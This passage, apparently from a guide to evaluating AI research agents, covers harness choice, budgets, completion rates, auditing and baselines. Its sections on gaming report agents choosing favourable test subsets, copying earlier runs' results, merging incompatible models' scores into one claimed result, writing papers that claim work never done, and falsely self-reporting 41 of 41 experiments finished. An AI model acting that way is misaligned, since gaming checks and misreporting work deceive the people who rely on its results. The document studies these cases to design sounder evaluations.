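In both AGENT4SCI and AutoResearchExam, the agent that was already ahead gained more from the added help. In AGENT4SCI, skills widened the gap between Opus and Codex from 6 to 12 percentage points. In AutoResearchExam, Bespoke Labs' hints widened the gap between Opus 5 and Muse Spark from 0.038 to 0.100, so evaluators who tested only with hints would have reported a much larger difference. The hint raised Muse Spark's score by almost as much as the rest of a full-length run, which ended at 0.449.

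Giving help to only some agents can also change their ranking. Without skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on the AGENT4SCI baselines by 6.8% on average, more than Codex without skills but less than Codex with them. An agent with extra guidance therefore needs its own entry in the results. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) uses a version of ASI-Bench in which a simulated researcher can offer advice on methods, and treats this as a collaborative condition, separate from autonomous performance. Even a small change to the stated objective, such as asking for calibrated probabilities as well as accurate predictions, creates a new condition.

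Instructions may also affect how honestly agents work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in a set of machine-learning tasks. In its small preliminary trials, agents were less likely to cheat when given both strict instructions to follow a scientific process and a harness that limited their freedom. Because the trials combined the two measures and covered few agents and runs, they can't show how much the instructions contributed.

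### When the same text suits one harness better

Lupidi and colleagues ran the AIRS-Bench tasks in two harnesses, AIRA-dojo and MLGym, and tried to keep the conditions similar. The agent got the same task description and one H200 GPU for 24 hours in both, but several differences remained.

| | AIRA-dojo (greedy search) | MLGym |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent finds the scoring code | In the prompt | In a shared folder |
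| Time limit for one solution | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Validation | Several splits of the training data | One 70/30 split |
| Solutions scored on the hidden test | All | Only the final one |
| GPT-4o's average normalised score | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| CWM's average normalised score | 0.29 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o was slightly ahead of CWM, a model for writing code, in AIRA-dojo but far behind it in MLGym. The two harnesses also search for solutions in different ways, so the scores don't show which difference affected the results. The time limit alone could matter, because an agent in MLGym cannot use a method that needs two hours of uninterrupted training.

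The same advice can help one agent more than another, as with AGENT4SCI's skills, which Zhong and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude Code and then adapted for Codex. With the skills, Opus improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks and Codex on 12. On PFDelta, a test about power flow in electrical grids, the skills raised Opus's improvement over the baseline from 64.4% to 91.0%, but Codex went from 4.6% better than the baseline to 12.8% worse.

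One possible reason is the timing of the checklist, which appears when the agent uses a tool after an hour has passed. In runs without skills, Opus kept working through the full 12 hours. Codex did about an hour of active work, started a long script and waited for it to finish. An agent that works this way would have few chances to see an hourly reminder. Run-to-run variation could also explain some of the difference.

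Extra tools can cause similar problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for running several experiments at once, because managing parallel work had been one of its main weaknesses. With the tool, its average normalised score was only 0.13. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

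### One harness for all, or each model's own

When comparing models, using the same harness for all of them removes one source of differences. Bespoke Labs runs every model in the Terminus 2 harness, which keeps the model's workspace and experiment history from one experiment to the next.

To test whether the choice of harness affected the ranking, the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on five tasks for 12 hours each in Terminus 2, Claude Code and Codex. The average rewards differed slightly, but the same model led in all three harnesses. This is some support for using Terminus 2, but two models can be ranked in only two ways, so the result is little evidence of whether closely matched models among the nine on the leaderboard would keep their places in another harness.

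Tests on other kinds of work suggest that a ranking of models in one harness might not hold in another. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined several models with four harnesses on general agent tasks. On 45 software-repair problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36.1% and MiniMax M3 30.6% when both used the Codex harness. In the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek solved 32.2% and MiniMax 62.8%. Someone who planned to use OpenCode but tested only in Codex would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

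A common harness can also hide differences between models by making too many decisions for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a data-collection test whose harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. With better scoring alone, the models remained tied because the harness still made the decisions.

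An agent's score also depends on its research harness. In AIRS-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.06 with one attempt at a solution and 0.31 when the AIRA-dojo harness organised a search through many revisions.

The case for native harnesses is that developers often build a model and its harness to work together, and customers use them together. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each model in its developer's own command-line tool. But some models score higher in another developer's harness. In ASI-Bench, Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.72 across the four guidance levels in Kimi Code and 27.34 in Claude Code, and MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.17 in MiMo Code and 23.25 in Claude Code. For Kimi K3, the difference was less than one point.

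Running every model in a common harness therefore measures how well each one works in that harness, while running each in its native harness compares complete products. Evaluators who want to compare the models themselves should run at least the leading ones in two or more harnesses on some of the tasks. If the models' ranking changes between harnesses, they should name the harness whenever they report which model is better.

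### Time, money and hardware

The same budget allows very different amounts of research on different tasks. In AGENT4SCI, eight GPUs for 12 hours give the agent 96 GPU-hours. One task about classifying astronomical events takes 4.5 GPU-hours to train once, and its official score is an average over five training runs. The budget therefore covers at most four full trials:

$$\frac{8 \times 12}{4.5 \times 5} \approx 4.3$$

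A model that predicts the octane rating of fuel trains in about a minute, so the same budget allows more than 5,000 training runs. An agent that plans carefully has the advantage on the astronomy task, while one that quickly tries many variations may do better on the fuel task.

The same spending limit can also affect some tasks more than others. ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent had $10 per run and spent an average of $1.62 on the primary sub-task in reinforcement learning and $9.66 on the one in image–text retrieval, so the limit probably mattered much more for retrieval.

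Garikaparthi and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex twice as much time and money as the GPT-5 agent, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Codex averaged 0.62, the GPT-5 agent 0.39, and Claude Code 0.24. The larger budget may not explain Codex's lead, because the GPT-5 agent did no better when the researchers resumed its best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. But an agent told at the start that it has 24 hours can choose longer experiments than one that gets an extension after 12.

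Agents given equal time can also differ in cost. At the goal-and-data level of ASI-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting scored 40.86 and cost about $684 for a pass through the benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 scored 40.70 and cost about $2,728. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.60 for about $1,550. A $1,000 limit would have ruled out the last two results.

The documentation also affects how many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) an agent uses. In ASI-Bench, agents used an average of 4.35 million tokens per task with the full procedure, 6.91 million with only the method, and about 5.4 million with neither. An agent given only the method can therefore use up a tight budget faster than one given neither, perhaps because it tries to reconstruct a method it would otherwise have avoided.

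Evaluators can't make every resource equal at once. In the same number of hours, a fast, expensive model will spend more money than a slow, cheap one. It makes sense to limit the resource that matters most for the intended use, record the others, and report the reasoning setting with the model's name. Bespoke Labs ran each model at the highest setting available at the time, but Muse Spark later got a higher one, so its score may no longer reflect its best performance.

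### Why the leader can change with the time window

AutoResearchExam's hourly curves show each model's average hidden-test reward. GPT-6 Astra often starts with a strong solution, and its fitted curve is highest for about the first three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 overtakes it. A three-hour test and a 24-hour test would therefore have different winners.

By hour 22, Fable is narrowly ahead of Astra on AUARC, Bespoke Labs' time-weighted average. Fable's reward first passed Astra's long before that, but its slower start had lowered its average.

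A simple example shows how this works. Agent A finds a solution worth 0.50 immediately and never improves it. Agent B starts with 0.40 and reaches 0.55 after six hours. B's AUARC over 12 hours is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.40 + 6 \times 0.55}{12} = 0.475$$

| Length of test | A's final reward | B's final reward | A's AUARC | B's AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
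| 24 hours | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.513 |

After 12 hours, B has the better solution but A has the higher AUARC. Their AUARCs are equal at hour 18, when B has trailed by 0.10 for six hours and led by 0.05 for 12.

AUARC is useful when a good result early is worth more than a slightly better one later. When only the final solution matters, the final reward is the better measure. AUARC also depends on clock time, so a model can score lower because its provider's servers are slow, even if its research decisions are as good as another model's.

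Evaluators need to choose the time limit before they see how scores change over time, or they could pick an hour when their preferred agent leads. The choice also depends on how long agents keep making progress. ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent levelled off after about nine hours, but in AutoResearchExam about 79% of Muse Spark's runs were still improving after 12 hours. If evaluators save a hidden score every hour, they can publish the whole curve, and readers can look up the scores at the time limit that matches their own use.

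### Testing the package before testing the agents

Before the first run, someone who did not help build the task should try to make a valid submission, even a poor one, using only the package. This helps find missing or contradictory instructions that would otherwise look like failures by the agent.

In the SVAMP package, for example, the description specifies a header above the 300 answers, but a comment in the scoring program is written for a file without one. The program always treats the first line as a header, so if an agent follows the comment, the program counts 299 answers and rejects the file, however good the predictions are. MLGym's general prompt could also confuse agents because it mentions a baseline script "if available" and baseline scores to beat, but AIRS-Bench provides no baseline.

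The check can be quite short:

1. Give the tester the same files, machine and permissions as the agent, and don't answer any questions.
2. Ask for the simplest submission that fits the required format, such as the same prediction in every row, and score it with the hidden grader.
3. If the package includes baseline code, have the tester run it and compare the result with the documented score.
4. Correct the package wherever the tester had to guess.
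5. Submit the same simple file from inside each harness, to catch differences in folders, permissions or time limits.

Garikaparthi and colleagues had people confirm that the starter code ran. In AGENT4SCI, two reviewers independently rechecked every task and settled disagreements by inspecting the code and running it again. If evaluators find a mistake after testing has begun, they have to correct it for every agent and repeat any runs it could have affected.

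## Classifying each run and counting completion

When testing ends, some runs have a score and others don't. An agent may have submitted nothing, submitted a file the grader can't read, or reached a good score by breaking the rules. In other runs, the evaluators' own equipment failed. How evaluators classify these runs determines the completion rate and the denominator of the win rate.

### Five classes, assigned in a fixed order

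Evaluators can place every run in exactly one class by asking four questions and stopping at the first that settles the matter:

1. Did a fault on the evaluators' side, such as a failed machine or a broken grader, change the conditions of the run? If so, the run is void.
2. Did the agent leave a result in the agreed place before the deadline? If not, the class is "no submission".
3. Could the grader score the result? If not, it is an invalid submission.
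4. Did an audit confirm that the agent broke a stated rule? If so, the run is disqualified. Every other run is valid.

If an agent cheats and then submits nothing, its run counts as "no submission", but the evaluators should still record the cheating, or they will undercount misconduct.

The void class is the easiest to misuse, because people look for technical faults when a run fails but rarely when it succeeds. If evaluators void failed runs that had a network outage but count successful runs that had one, the completion rate rises even though the agent did no better. They should search the logs of every run for the same faults, preferably before anyone sees the scores, and void every run with a long enough outage, whether or not it succeeded.

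A crash that looks like a computer failure from outside may be the agent's fault rather than the evaluators'. In one ResearchGym run, Garikaparthi and colleagues saw Claude Code try to clean up duplicate processes by terminating every Python process on the machine, including its own.

Harness faults are harder to assign. After repeated connection failures, Codex could silently open a new conversation and lose everything it had learned about the task. Garikaparthi and colleagues watched for this and restored the original session. Restoring it makes sense if the aim is to measure research ability, but an ordinary user would have had a failed run. Since the harness is part of the agent, its bugs should normally count against the agent, and evaluators who work around a bug should say so.

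| What happened | Class |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' server failed halfway through | Void |
| The agent terminated its own process and left no result | No submission |
| The model refused the task | No submission |
| Time ran out, but a usable file was in place | Valid |
| The file had 299 rows instead of 300 | Invalid |
| The file had 299 rows because the instructions contradicted each other | Void for every agent, after which the evaluators correct the task |
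| The agent copied results left on the disk from another run, against the rules | Disqualified |

Evaluators can replace a void run with a new one or resume it from the point of interruption. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed interrupted runs from saved transcripts, because starting again would have wasted many hours of work. For Claude Code, they had to paste the old transcript into a new session, truncated to 140,000 characters if longer. A resumed agent could therefore know less about its earlier work than an uninterrupted one. Evaluators should report how many runs they resumed or replaced for each agent.

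### Which runs belong in the denominator

Void runs say nothing about the agent, so they drop out. All the others stay in:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{valid runs}}{\text{all runs} - \text{void runs}}$$

The win rate should use the same denominator. Suppose evaluators start 60 runs each for two agents.

| | Void | No submission | Invalid | Disqualified | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
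| Agent A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Agent B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 44 |

By the formula, A completes 42 of 56 runs and B completes 44 of 58. Other rules give quite different results:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs out of all runs except void ones | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Void runs count as failures | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Runs without a submission drop out too | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Disqualified runs drop out too | 79.2% | 93.6% |
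| Disqualified runs count as complete | 80.4% | 94.8% |

B is slightly ahead under the first rule, but A leads by five points if the evaluators leave out runs without a submission. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could make either agent the winner. Leaving out disqualified runs is even worse, because it rewards B for cheating on tasks it might otherwise have failed.

If the evaluators can't replace the void runs, they can still calculate how much those runs could have changed the completion rate. A's rate over all 60 runs would have been between 42/60 (70.0%), if all four void runs had failed, and 46/60 (76.7%), if all four had succeeded. Creadore and Woakz (2026), in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, used the same reasoning for 448 missing timings among 8,843 records of tool use by their AI system, Praxa.

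Their audit also shows how an exemption can hide failures. Praxa had failed 27 of 139 test cases, but the test report listed "zero gating failures" because the developers had marked all 27 as known gaps, which the release check ignored. Creadore and Woakz point out that both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second might think the system had passed every test.

Dropping tasks from a benchmark can have a similar effect. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) uses MLE-bench to test Praxist, a system in which several agents build on one another's experiments. Praxist won medals on 60 of the 75 tasks (80.0%), compared with 55 (73.3%) for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. Both percentages use all 75 tasks, so a task without a scorable entry counts as one without a medal. If Claude Code had failed to submit on five tasks and the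 researchers had dropped them for that system alone, its rate would have risen to 55/70 (78.6%), and Praxist's lead would have shrunk from 6.7 percentage points to 1.4.

Before the first run, evaluators should therefore write down:

- which faults make a run void, and who decides;
- which part of the task the agent has to finish;
- what happens to partial work at the deadline;
- whether an earlier, clean submission still counts if the agent later breaks a rule.

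### What counts as finished

Even with a fixed denominator, the completion rate depends on how much the agent has to deliver. In ResearchGym, the agent completed 80% of primary sub-tasks but only 26.5% of all sub-tasks, partly because it was instructed to get a result on the primary sub-task before trying the others.

The 26.5% is also an average of five task averages, which hides large differences between runs. On materials-science tokenization, the agent completed an average of 27.8% of the 12 sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues report a spread consistent with one run that completed ten sub-tasks and two that completed none.

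Codex's completion rate, like the GPT-5 agent's, did not match the quality of its results. In Garikaparthi and colleagues' single run per task, Codex completed 17% of the continual-learning sub-tasks and came within about 2% of the reference solution on the primary sub-task. It completed every time-series sub-task, but its normalised score on the primary one was only 0.17.

At the other extreme, a low bar can make completion useless for telling agents apart. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gave agents six laboratory problems, such as finding better catalysts. The agent chooses a batch of designs to measure, receives results based on published experiments, and uses them to choose the next batch. After the last batch, it submits a small program that predicts how well unmeasured designs would perform. To pass, the agent must have found enough good designs, and its program must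 rank the unmeasured ones accurately.

Wen and Liu ran ten agents three times on each of six problems. All 180 runs used every batch and delivered a program that passed the format check, but only 51 met the standards for both finding good designs and prediction. Of the other 129, 29 failed only on finding good designs, 34 only on prediction, and 66 on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 18 of their runs, but Haiku passed none and Astra passed 13.

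The requirements for a task can also become stricter during a research project, because decisions made in one week limit what is acceptable in the next. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks taken from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. The agent receives one request from the middle of a project, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's original, disorganized files, including old drafts and failed attempts. A language model checks the result against a list of requirements, about 16 per task on average.

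In one task, the agent has to repair a training program that has stopped working. Two runs got it working again. One met all 20 requirements, while the other met 16 because it had changed parts of the method that a paper in the project folder required. A test that only checked whether the program ran would have passed both.

To see how much such requirements matter, Lin and colleagues scored the same deliveries twice. They first counted only general professional standards and what the current request asked for, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of runs. When they added all the other requirements, most of them from the project's history and files, the rates fell to 39.6%, 30.7% and 28.0%.

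Some drop in pass rates was inevitable, because a run must meet every requirement to pass and a longer list gives it more ways to fail. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. Kimi led DeepSeek by 0.4 points on the short list but trailed it by 11.6 points on the full one.

An all-or-nothing rule also hides near misses. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the seven models, met 92.7% of a task's requirements on average but met all of them in 66.2% of runs. In 47 of its 76 failed runs, it missed just one or two requirements.

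The strictest definition of completion here comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would need. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers, with code and logs. Only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the instructions required, and 15 met at least 90% of the delivery requirements. The usual problem was inadequate files or records, such as missing training logs or no dated plan from before the experiments.

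| Runs | Looser definition | Rate | Stricter definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym, GPT-5 | Valid result on the primary sub-task | 80% | Share of all sub-tasks completed | 26.5% |
| Autonomous Science Bench, ten agents | Program passes the format check | 100% | Meets both scientific standards | 28.3% |
| ARE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Current request and general standards | 69.3% | Every requirement | 39.6% |
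| ARE-bench, Kimi K3 | Current request and general standards | 69.8% | Every requirement | 28.0% |
| Into the Unknown, nine agents | At least 90% of delivery requirements | 11.1% | Every delivery requirement | 0.7% |

When comparing research agents, it usually makes sense to define completion narrowly, as producing a valid, scorable result on the primary task. Evaluators can then report stricter standards under separate names. If completion includes quality, a reader can't tell whether an agent with a low completion rate delivers nothing or poor work.

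Whatever the definition, the agent should not apply it to its own run. In one run that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether all its experiments had finished. The program reported 41 out of 41, but Fable had built it from an incomplete schedule, and four experiments in the original plan had never started.

### Reaching 100% without doing the research

An agent can reach 100% completion by only rerunning the baseline, and in some benchmarks it can do so without running anything. In Auto-MD-bench, a copy of the placeholder predictions would pass the format check, and in REE, the agent could submit the program supplied at the start unchanged.

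Evaluators can count a run with an unchanged file as valid, mark it as unchanged, and use the win rate to show that it achieved nothing. This is simpler than disqualifying unchanged files, a rule an agent could get around by altering one number. Evaluators can also put two artificial agents through the whole evaluation, one that submits the placeholder file and one that resubmits the baseline. If a real agent's results are similar to theirs, its high completion rate means little.

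Wen and Liu require something similar before they release a problem. An agent that does nothing must fail, a reference solution must pass, and prediction programs built without any new measurements must fail the prediction test. They also try simple strategies that choose designs without looking at the results. On the biosensor problem, which concerns a protein that detects lead, one such strategy passed both tests on 2 of 30 splits of the data. That is within their 10% limit, but it makes a single pass on that problem weaker evidence than it may appear.

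Lin and colleagues also test their judge with an empty delivery and with one that looks complete but has false content. The empty one should score close to zero, and the false one clearly below real runs. The second test is useful for any benchmark that uses a language model to judge completion, since the model may score a tidy report too highly.

Repeating failed runs, as Zhong and colleagues did in AGENT4SCI, can also produce a completion rate of 100%. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of producing a usable result each time, and each attempt is independent. With up to $k$ attempts, the chance of at least one usable result is

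$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^k$$

An agent with a 60% chance of completing each attempt has a completion rate of 60% with one attempt, 84% with two and about 94% with three. If the evaluators continue until they get a result, completion is 100% whatever the agent's reliability. This agent would need 1.67 attempts on average, or 20 hours for a task with a 12-hour limit, while a perfectly reliable agent would need 12 hours.

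Repeating runs was reasonable for Zhong and colleagues because they wanted to know how far agents could improve scientific models, not to rank the agents. When comparing agents, evaluators should classify each run by its first attempt. They can still repeat the run to learn how good a finished result would be, but they need to report that result separately, with the number of attempts.

Restarting an agent within the same run is different if the rules allow it for every agent, because the restarts are then part of the procedure under test and no failed attempt disappears from the count. Lee and colleagues found in early trials that agents often stopped before their work was complete, so in the main test they restarted each agent up to five times in the same workspace and asked it to check what was missing. Even with these restarts, only one submission was complete.

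### How agents game an evaluation

A result can pass the format check and still be worthless because of how the agent obtained it. In the AGENT4SCI pilot, where agents reported their own scores, the gaming that Zhong and colleagues found on 5 of the 12 tasks was of four kinds:

- reporting results from only a favourable part of the test set;
- using information from the test set to improve or choose a model;
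- changing the metric or the scoring program;
- writing the final outputs directly into the code, or copying them from an earlier run.

Zhong and colleagues note that none of this requires bad intent. Where the original code leaves the metric or test set unclear, an agent has to choose one, and it may choose whichever gives the best score.

In the main study, where separate agents did the scoring and the auditing, the auditor flagged no runs at all.

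The auditor was normally Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the agents being tested. To check for favouritism, Zhong and colleagues had three other agents re-audit half of each agent's runs, and none flagged anything either. Auditors from three model families also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, and human reviewers agreed with the verdicts on a sample of clean runs.

This is good evidence that the new arrangement prevents the kinds of gaming seen in the pilot. It doesn't show that the agents had become more honest, because they no longer had access to the test set or control over the score, and Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the unclear metrics and data splits.

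ResearchGym gives the agent more room to misreport results, because the agent runs the grading script itself. On the image–text retrieval task, Claude Code trained one version that was good at finding text for an image and another that was good at finding images for a text. Each scored 0.1% in the other direction. Claude Code then reported the two good scores, 79.0% and 79.26%, as the results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues found this when they checked the run, and they threw out the result.

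In an earlier run on the time-series task, Claude Code could not generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders from previous runs and copied their results. The evaluators had also made a mistake by leaving those folders accessible. Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated the workspaces before the final runs, which is better than relying on an auditor to notice copying.

Wen and Liu keep the official record of experiments themselves. The agent orders measurements through a laboratory service, which writes each order and result to a log the agent cannot change. The agent could still describe its work falsely, but it would gain nothing because the grader uses the log.

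Written reports are much harder to protect. *Into the Unknown* reports that 114 of its 135 papers failed the integrity check. It found 90 papers that did not match their own code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 that claimed work the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these problems. The 21 papers that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

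Not all of these failures are cheating, since a mismatch between paper and code may be a careless error. A paper fails if it violates a single integrity requirement, but this strict threshold does not explain most of the failures. If papers had to meet only 90% of the integrity requirements, 104 would still fail, including every paper from the other six agents.

Evaluators can disqualify runs for serious violations and count the others as errors in the work. Disqualifying all 114 would penalize a careless description as heavily as an invented experiment. Garikaparthi and colleagues grade violations by severity. Editing the grading program or inventing results is critical, while presenting a training score as a test score leads to human review.

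### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors sometimes flag honest runs and sometimes miss cheating. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a GPT-5 agent to audit 42 real runs, some of them incomplete, for well under a dollar each. The auditor called 11 runs suspicious and sent 16 for human review. The researchers checked its verdicts and found real cheating in every suspicious run, but warned that it may have missed other cases. It called none of the seven Claude Code runs suspicious but sent six of them for review, so checking only the suspicious runs would not have been enough.

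When cheating is rare, many of the runs that even an accurate auditor flags can be honest. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 200 runs, and the auditor catches 80% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. It will flag about 8 cheating runs and 6 honest ones, so more than two in five flags will be wrong. A person should therefore confirm each violation from the logs before the evaluators disqualify a run.

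People should also check a random sample of the runs that the auditor cleared. If they check 50 and find no cheating, the true rate of cheating among the cleared runs could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Repeating an audit with the same model reduces random errors but not bias. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge every paper four times and counted a requirement as met only if at least three verdicts agreed. Astra's own papers scored best on integrity. That ranking may well be right, but four verdicts from the same model can't rule out leniency towards its own way of writing. A second judge from another developer, as in AGENT4SCI, is a better test of this bias.

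Disqualifications need their own column in the results because, unlike missing files, they depend on rules and auditors. ResearchGym's comparison of harnesses uses a dash both for the result that Claude Code had assembled from two incompatible versions and for two other tasks where it produced no valid submission. A reader who saw only those figures would think that Claude Code had failed in the same way three times.

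The separate column can also change which agent someone chooses. Agents A and B in the example above have almost the same completion rate, 75.0% and 75.9%, but A broke the rules in 3 of its 56 non-void runs and B in 11 of 58. For unsupervised research, A is probably the safer choice, even though it more often fails to deliver a usable file.

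## Deciding whether a run beat the baseline

A valid run counts as a win only if its score beats a baseline. Evaluators have to choose that baseline, measure it under the same conditions as the agents' results, and decide how far above it a run must score. Each choice can change the win rate, even if the agents' work stays the same.

### What a win over each baseline means

STEMBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026), has 12 research problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, each with two measured baselines. The lower baseline requires no knowledge of the field, and on some tasks it predicts the same typical value for every case. The upper baseline reproduces a published expert method. On a task about recognising the sprays of particles that top quarks produce, the lower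 baseline scores 0.063 and the expert method 0.884. A run that scores 0.5 on this task would beat the lower baseline but not the expert method.

Eight models each attempted all 12 tasks three times. The best model's average was above the lower baseline on every task, but above the expert method on only seven. On six tasks the lower baseline scores zero or close to it, so almost any positive score is a win. Some runs still failed to win, because 88 of the 288 scored exactly zero.

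| Baseline | Example | What a win means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | STEMBench's lower baseline | The agent found some useful pattern in the data | Almost any working model wins |
| Simple model at fixed settings | Auto-MD-bench | The agent did better than a routine first attempt | Ordinary tuning may be enough |
| Supplied starter code | ResearchGym | The agent improved on a method it could read and run | The agent can try small changes until one gets lucky |
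| Published best | AIRS-Bench, AGENT4SCI | The agent passed the best result the evaluators could find | The result may be old, or little contested |
| Expert solution | REE, STEMBench's upper baseline | The agent did better than a specialist's solution | The bar depends on how much work the specialist put in |

A published best can be a weak baseline. In AIRS-Bench, one of the four published results that agents beat was a forecast of ride-share data with an average error of 1.185, made by a general forecasting model not trained on that dataset. An agent trained a small network on the data and reached 1.153. On another of the four tasks, which is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the published best of 90.5% came from a single fine-tuned language model. The winning agent combined two such models and reached 93.1%. Both results improve on the published record, but a determined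 expert might have done at least as well.

Lupidi and colleagues checked each published result by hand and replaced it when they found a better one. They report that tracking the best results is harder than ever, partly because researchers submit so many papers and no single site collects the results.

The best baseline depends on what the evaluators want to claim. They need the strongest existing method that can run within the agent's limits if they want to claim that the agent can advance a field. A simple standard model is a fair comparison for the claim that the agent can take over routine modelling. Evaluators can also count wins against two baselines, as STEMBench's design allows, provided they name the baseline next to each win rate.

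### Rerunning the baseline under the test's own conditions

A published score comes from someone else's test, which may have been easier or harder to pass. For example, in the 153 runs with 18 models in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents tried to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. A lower loss means the model predicts text better.

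The public leaderboard for this problem had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps. For its own check, Prime Intellect trained each entry eight times and required an average loss below 3.27859. The baseline needed 3,290 steps to pass this check, so the agents started from that number.

An entry that passed at 3,270 steps would beat the baseline's 3,290 under the same check, but would wrongly look like a loss next to the leaderboard's 3,250. No agent's best result fell between the two baseline figures, so using the leaderboard figure would not have changed which agents won. It would have made the narrowest win look less convincing, because Kimi K2.7's 3,240 steps beat the rerun baseline by 50 but the leaderboard figure by only 10.

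If the agents' test is easier than the one used for the published score, an agent can beat that score by submitting the same method that produced it, and the run will be wrongly counted as a win.

In AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues reran the best published method for each task and accepted the task only if their result matched the paper's within a set tolerance. They then measured each agent's improvement over the rerun score. ResearchGym takes its baseline scores from the original papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues reran the withheld methods and got scores close to the published ones, so a large mismatch between the published baseline scores and a rerun is unlikely, but a win by a fraction of a point would be hard to trust.

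A fair rerun of the baseline uses the same test data, scoring code and hardware limits as the agents' runs, and averages results over the same number of training runs. Evaluators also need to decide how much tuning the baseline gets. An agent with 12 hours can try hundreds of settings on a small model, so it may beat a baseline with default settings through tuning alone. Prime Intellect starts from a baseline that people had already tuned, which leaves less to gain from tuning. Evaluators can also run an automatic search over the baseline's settings, with the same computing budget as the agent.

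### Why a higher score is not enough

An agent that retrains the baseline's code with a new random seed will get a slightly different score. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values and the order of the data. The new score is about as likely to be above the baseline's average as below it, so the agent wins about half the time without improving anything.

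With three runs, the chance of at least one such win is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

or 87.5%. This assumes that the evaluators know the baseline's average exactly. If they ran the baseline only once, the figure is 75%, because each of the four equally good runs has the same chance of being the highest.

Fixing the seed does not remove all variation. In Prime Intellect's test, the loss changed when an agent ran the same code twice with the same seed, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of the instructions, and agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs.

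Results varied much less between runs with the same seed than between runs with different seeds. Agents therefore trained two versions with the same seed, which let them detect differences that would otherwise have required many more training runs. Evaluators can compare an agent's program with the baseline in the same way, as long as the seed affects both programs similarly.

### Deriving a margin

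To limit false wins, evaluators can require a run to beat the baseline by a margin. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the baseline's score when they retrain it with different seeds. They run the baseline $m$ times and take the average. If the agent's program is no better than the baseline and varies by the same amount, its score has variance $s^2$ and the baseline's average has variance $s^2/m$. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

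$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{m} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

A normally distributed difference with an average of zero exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. For a false-win rate of 5%, the margin is therefore

$$1.645 \times s \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

Suppose a baseline averages 82.0% accuracy over five runs, and $s$ is known to be 0.6 points. The margin is 1.80 × 0.6 = 1.08 points, so a run needs 83.1% to win. A score of 82.7% is higher than the baseline average but does not count as a win.

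Evaluators rarely know $s$ in advance. If they estimate it from the same $m$ runs, they need a larger margin, because a few runs may score close together by chance. Replacing 1.645 with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution corrects for this.

| Baseline runs | Margin if $s$ is known | Margin if $s$ comes from the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 $s$ | Impossible to estimate |
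| 3 | 1.90 $s$ | 3.37 $s$ |
| 5 | 1.80 $s$ | 2.34 $s$ |
| 10 | 1.73 $s$ | 1.92 $s$ |
| 20 | 1.69 $s$ | 1.77 $s$ |

Going from three baseline runs to ten reduces the margin from 3.37 to 1.92 estimated standard deviations. The extra runs are usually worthwhile because the evaluators do one set of baseline runs per task and reuse it for every agent.

The formula also assumes that the agent's program's scores vary as much as the baseline's. If they vary twice as much, a margin of 1.80 $s$ produces false wins about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

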